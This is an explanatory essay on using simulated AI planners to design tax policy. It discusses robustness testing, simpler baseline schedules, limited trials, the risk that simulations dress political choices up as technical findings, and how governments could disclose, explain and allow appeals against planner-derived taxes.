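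Zheng and colleagues defend modeling taxpayers as rational agents, arguing that people have good reasons to get tax decisions right because the stakes are high and they face the same decision every year. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *Deep mechanism design*, a review mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. They point out that real decisions are often noisy or short-sighted, so designers may need to model how people actually behave. The Democratic AI experiments support their view, though taxpayers have far longer to learn than the simulated rational players in those experiments did, and may have an accountant to help.

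Dubey and colleagues set out a useful protocol for language models that steer simulated economies. They train with several standard macroeconomic models and test on others left out of training. They also reserve data on real shocks, from the pandemic and from European monetary policy, for a single test after they have chosen the final model, so that they can't keep adjusting the model until it passes. They expect training on several economies to make a policy more robust, but not to remove errors in the simulated economies. If no simulator includes tax evasion, a policy can pass all the tests and still fail in practice because people evade the tax.

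### A simpler schedule

The planner's schedule should then be compared with a much simpler policy, such as a flat tax with a rebate or the existing schedule with one rate changed. Dubey and colleagues' comparisons include doing nothing, choosing random actions and following a simple rule. For a fair comparison, the simple policy's settings should also be tuned, and both policies should be tested with the unfamiliar agents and altered assumptions.

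Zheng and colleagues found that their planner's irregular taxes produced higher welfare than simpler ones but might be harder to explain. The sizes of those welfare gains should also be compared in economies the planner wasn't trained in. If an irregular schedule produces 8% more welfare than a simpler one in the training economy but only 1% more in others, most of its advantage came from fitting the details of one simulation, and the simpler tax is probably the better choice.

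Mistakes are also easier to find in a simple policy. In the pandemic study, Trott and colleagues used policies in which each input had a visible weight, so they could see that the policies relaxed restrictions as time passed, independent of any change in infections or vaccinations. This may have worked well for the 2020 outbreak, but it would be dangerous in a pandemic that peaked later. A large neural network could have learned the same rule without anyone noticing.

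### A limited trial

Only a trial can show how real people respond to the new policy. In the two-person economy, a 10% tax would reduce output by 2.6% if the elasticity is 0.25 and by 10% if it is 1. The poorer person gains in both cases, so the government can use a 10% tax to learn how people respond, at little risk, before it considers a 75% tax.

Real trials are harder to interpret. If output also rises and falls by 5% a year for other reasons, one year's figures may not show the tax's effect, and the government would need a comparison group. Slow responses are a more serious problem. People may hardly change their hours in the first year but choose different careers over the next ten. The trial would then seem to confirm the low elasticity, and the government would go ahead with a tax that is far too high.

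A small trial can also miss effects that spread through markets. In Gather-Trade-Build, a tax on the best builder lowered the price of wood and hurt the gatherers. If a trial taxed only a few builders in a large town, the price of wood would barely move. A trial across a whole region would capture more of this effect, though builders might leave the region more readily than they would leave the country.

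A trial also raises an ethical problem, because it taxes some people more than their neighbours for the sake of research. At a minimum, the legislature should approve the trial, and the government should announce in advance how long it will last and what results would end it early.

### Does any government use a simulated planner?

No government is publicly known to set taxes with a trained planner. In 2021, Trott and colleagues wrote that policymakers had not widely adopted machine learning, including simulations of this kind. A year later, Zheng and colleagues said their results weren't ready to use as real policy. ForkLog, a news site, reported in 2022 that the DeepMind researchers behind Democratic AI had no plans to develop policymaking tools. Mi and colleagues still describe their 2026 model as "only a starting point". A finance ministry could be experimenting privately, but nothing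 in these statements suggests that one is close to using such a planner.

Companies have begun to use related methods to recommend policies. Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies for a world where artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work, displaces many workers. Its scenarios range from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs labour. The researchers used an automated evaluation with multiple agents to score policies from a list, whereas the AI Economist's planner searches for new tax rates.

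The paper recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax, under which people with low incomes receive more from the tax system than they pay. The flat tax with an equal rebate in the two-person economy works this way. At a rate of 37.5%, the rebate is 1.17 coins, so anyone who earns less than 3.125 coins receives more than they pay. The best rate for a negative income tax therefore also depends on the elasticity, and policymakers who adopt one would still have to settle the hardest number.

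The paper calls its strategy "least regret", which usually means choosing a policy that won't turn out much worse than the best alternative, whatever happens. The 55% tax is an example. But such a policy protects only against the possibilities considered when choosing it. A policy that works at every level of automation could still fail if people respond to taxes differently than expected.

Jacobs and Imas (2026), in an essay also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate 11 policies by their effects on people's agency and welfare, their durability across scenarios, and their feasibility. Keeping these criteria separate is helpful because a reader who cares more about feasibility than agency can reach a different conclusion, whereas a planner's single score would hide how the criteria were weighted.

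Automated scores can vary a lot with the model that produces them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports how several language models scored the European Union's Digital Markets Act. On civil and human rights, GPT-5.2 gave it 29 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 53.75. On antitrust, four general-purpose models gave scores from 78.75 to 100, while a model calibrated to the study's own scoring guide gave about 50. Anyone using such scores should repeat the scoring with different models, though these results don't show that DeepMind's evaluation is unreliable.

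### Passing off a choice as a result

A simulation can make a political choice look like a technical finding. In the two-person economy, three officials who want different tax rates could each get the rate they want and truthfully say that the computer had found the best policy. One who wants no tax can maximise total output. One who wants 37.5% can maximise the poorer person's consumption with an elasticity of 1, and one who wants 75% can keep that objective and lower the elasticity to 0.25.

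In the pandemic study, when Trott and colleagues had the simulated federal government give health four times as much weight relative to the economy, average payments rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. They reported both results. A government that published only one would have hidden the most important decision, which was how to weigh health against the economy.

Salesforce commissioned an outside human rights assessment before it released the study. In the company's summary of the research and its risks, *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, the assessors warn that a simulation gives policy recommendations "a veneer of precision and objectivity" and that officials might adjust the settings until they get the result they want. They also warn of discrimination, because the simulation had no data broken down by race, gender or age and so couldn't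 show whether a policy harmed one group more than others.

Salesforce responded by removing interactive controls from its public website and requiring people to state their intended use before getting the code. It also published a "simulation card" that lists the data, assumptions and limitations. Restricting the code may prevent some misuse, but it also makes a government's claims harder for the public to check. Zheng and colleagues argue that if a real policy is based on a simulation, people should be able to inspect the code. For a tax that everyone has to pay, the case for openness seems much stronger.

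### Disclosure, explanation and appeal

Publishing the code isn't enough, since very few taxpayers could run it. A government that relies on a simulated planner should also publish:

- the objective in plain language, who chose it, and which alternatives they rejected
- the response to taxes that the simulation implies, next to estimates for real people
- every version of the search that the government ran, including those that gave an unwelcome answer
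- the predicted effect on each income group, and on any other group the policy might harm
- the smallest change in the assumptions that would change the recommendation

The last item is probably the most useful. A legislator who reads that the 75% tax is best only if the elasticity is close to 0.25 can ask an independent economist whether it is.

A tax may be easy to explain even when the search that produced it isn't. If the tax has seven fixed rates, people can work out their bills without knowing how anyone found those rates. A neural network that resets the rates every year is harder to defend, because people can't predict their future taxes and plan for them.

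A taxpayer who thinks the government has miscalculated their bill can appeal to the ordinary courts or tax tribunals. Someone who thinks the tax schedule is unfair because, for example, the simulation misrepresented disabled workers needs another way to appeal. An independent body could have the power to rerun the simulation with corrected assumptions and require the government to respond to the result. Without access to the model, the complainant could show that the tax had hurt them but not why the government had failed to predict the harm.

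### Who controls the tool

Supporters want simulated planners to advise elected governments, which would still make the decisions. Zheng and colleagues hope that open models will make policymaking more democratic, because outsiders could test an official's assumptions and propose alternatives. Governments already depend on technical forecasts, and a good simulation might expose harm that a minister would otherwise overlook. Tax policy involves value judgements whether or not governments use simulations.

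Critics can reply that whoever produces advice gains power from it. The people who run the simulation decide which objectives to offer, which behaviour to include and which results to show. An elected minister who sees three options has little control over the thousands that the planner rejected. Running a large simulation also takes data, computing power and specialists, which a technology company is more likely to have than an opposition party or a charity.

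Google DeepMind may also have a stake in what its researchers recommend. It develops the technology whose economic effects they want policy to address, and that policy might include taxes on companies like Google DeepMind. A government would be unwise to rely on their recommendations without a separate assessment by people who have no such interest. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and publishing them lets others object.

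The Netherlands, where an agency assesses election programmes, offers a partial model for keeping elected politicians in control. A similar agency could run a simulated planner for the government and the opposition on the same terms, with each side choosing its own objective. The agency would have to be independent enough to report that a minister's preferred tax had failed its tests, and the legislature would need the right to reject the planner's advice without proposing a policy that scores better.
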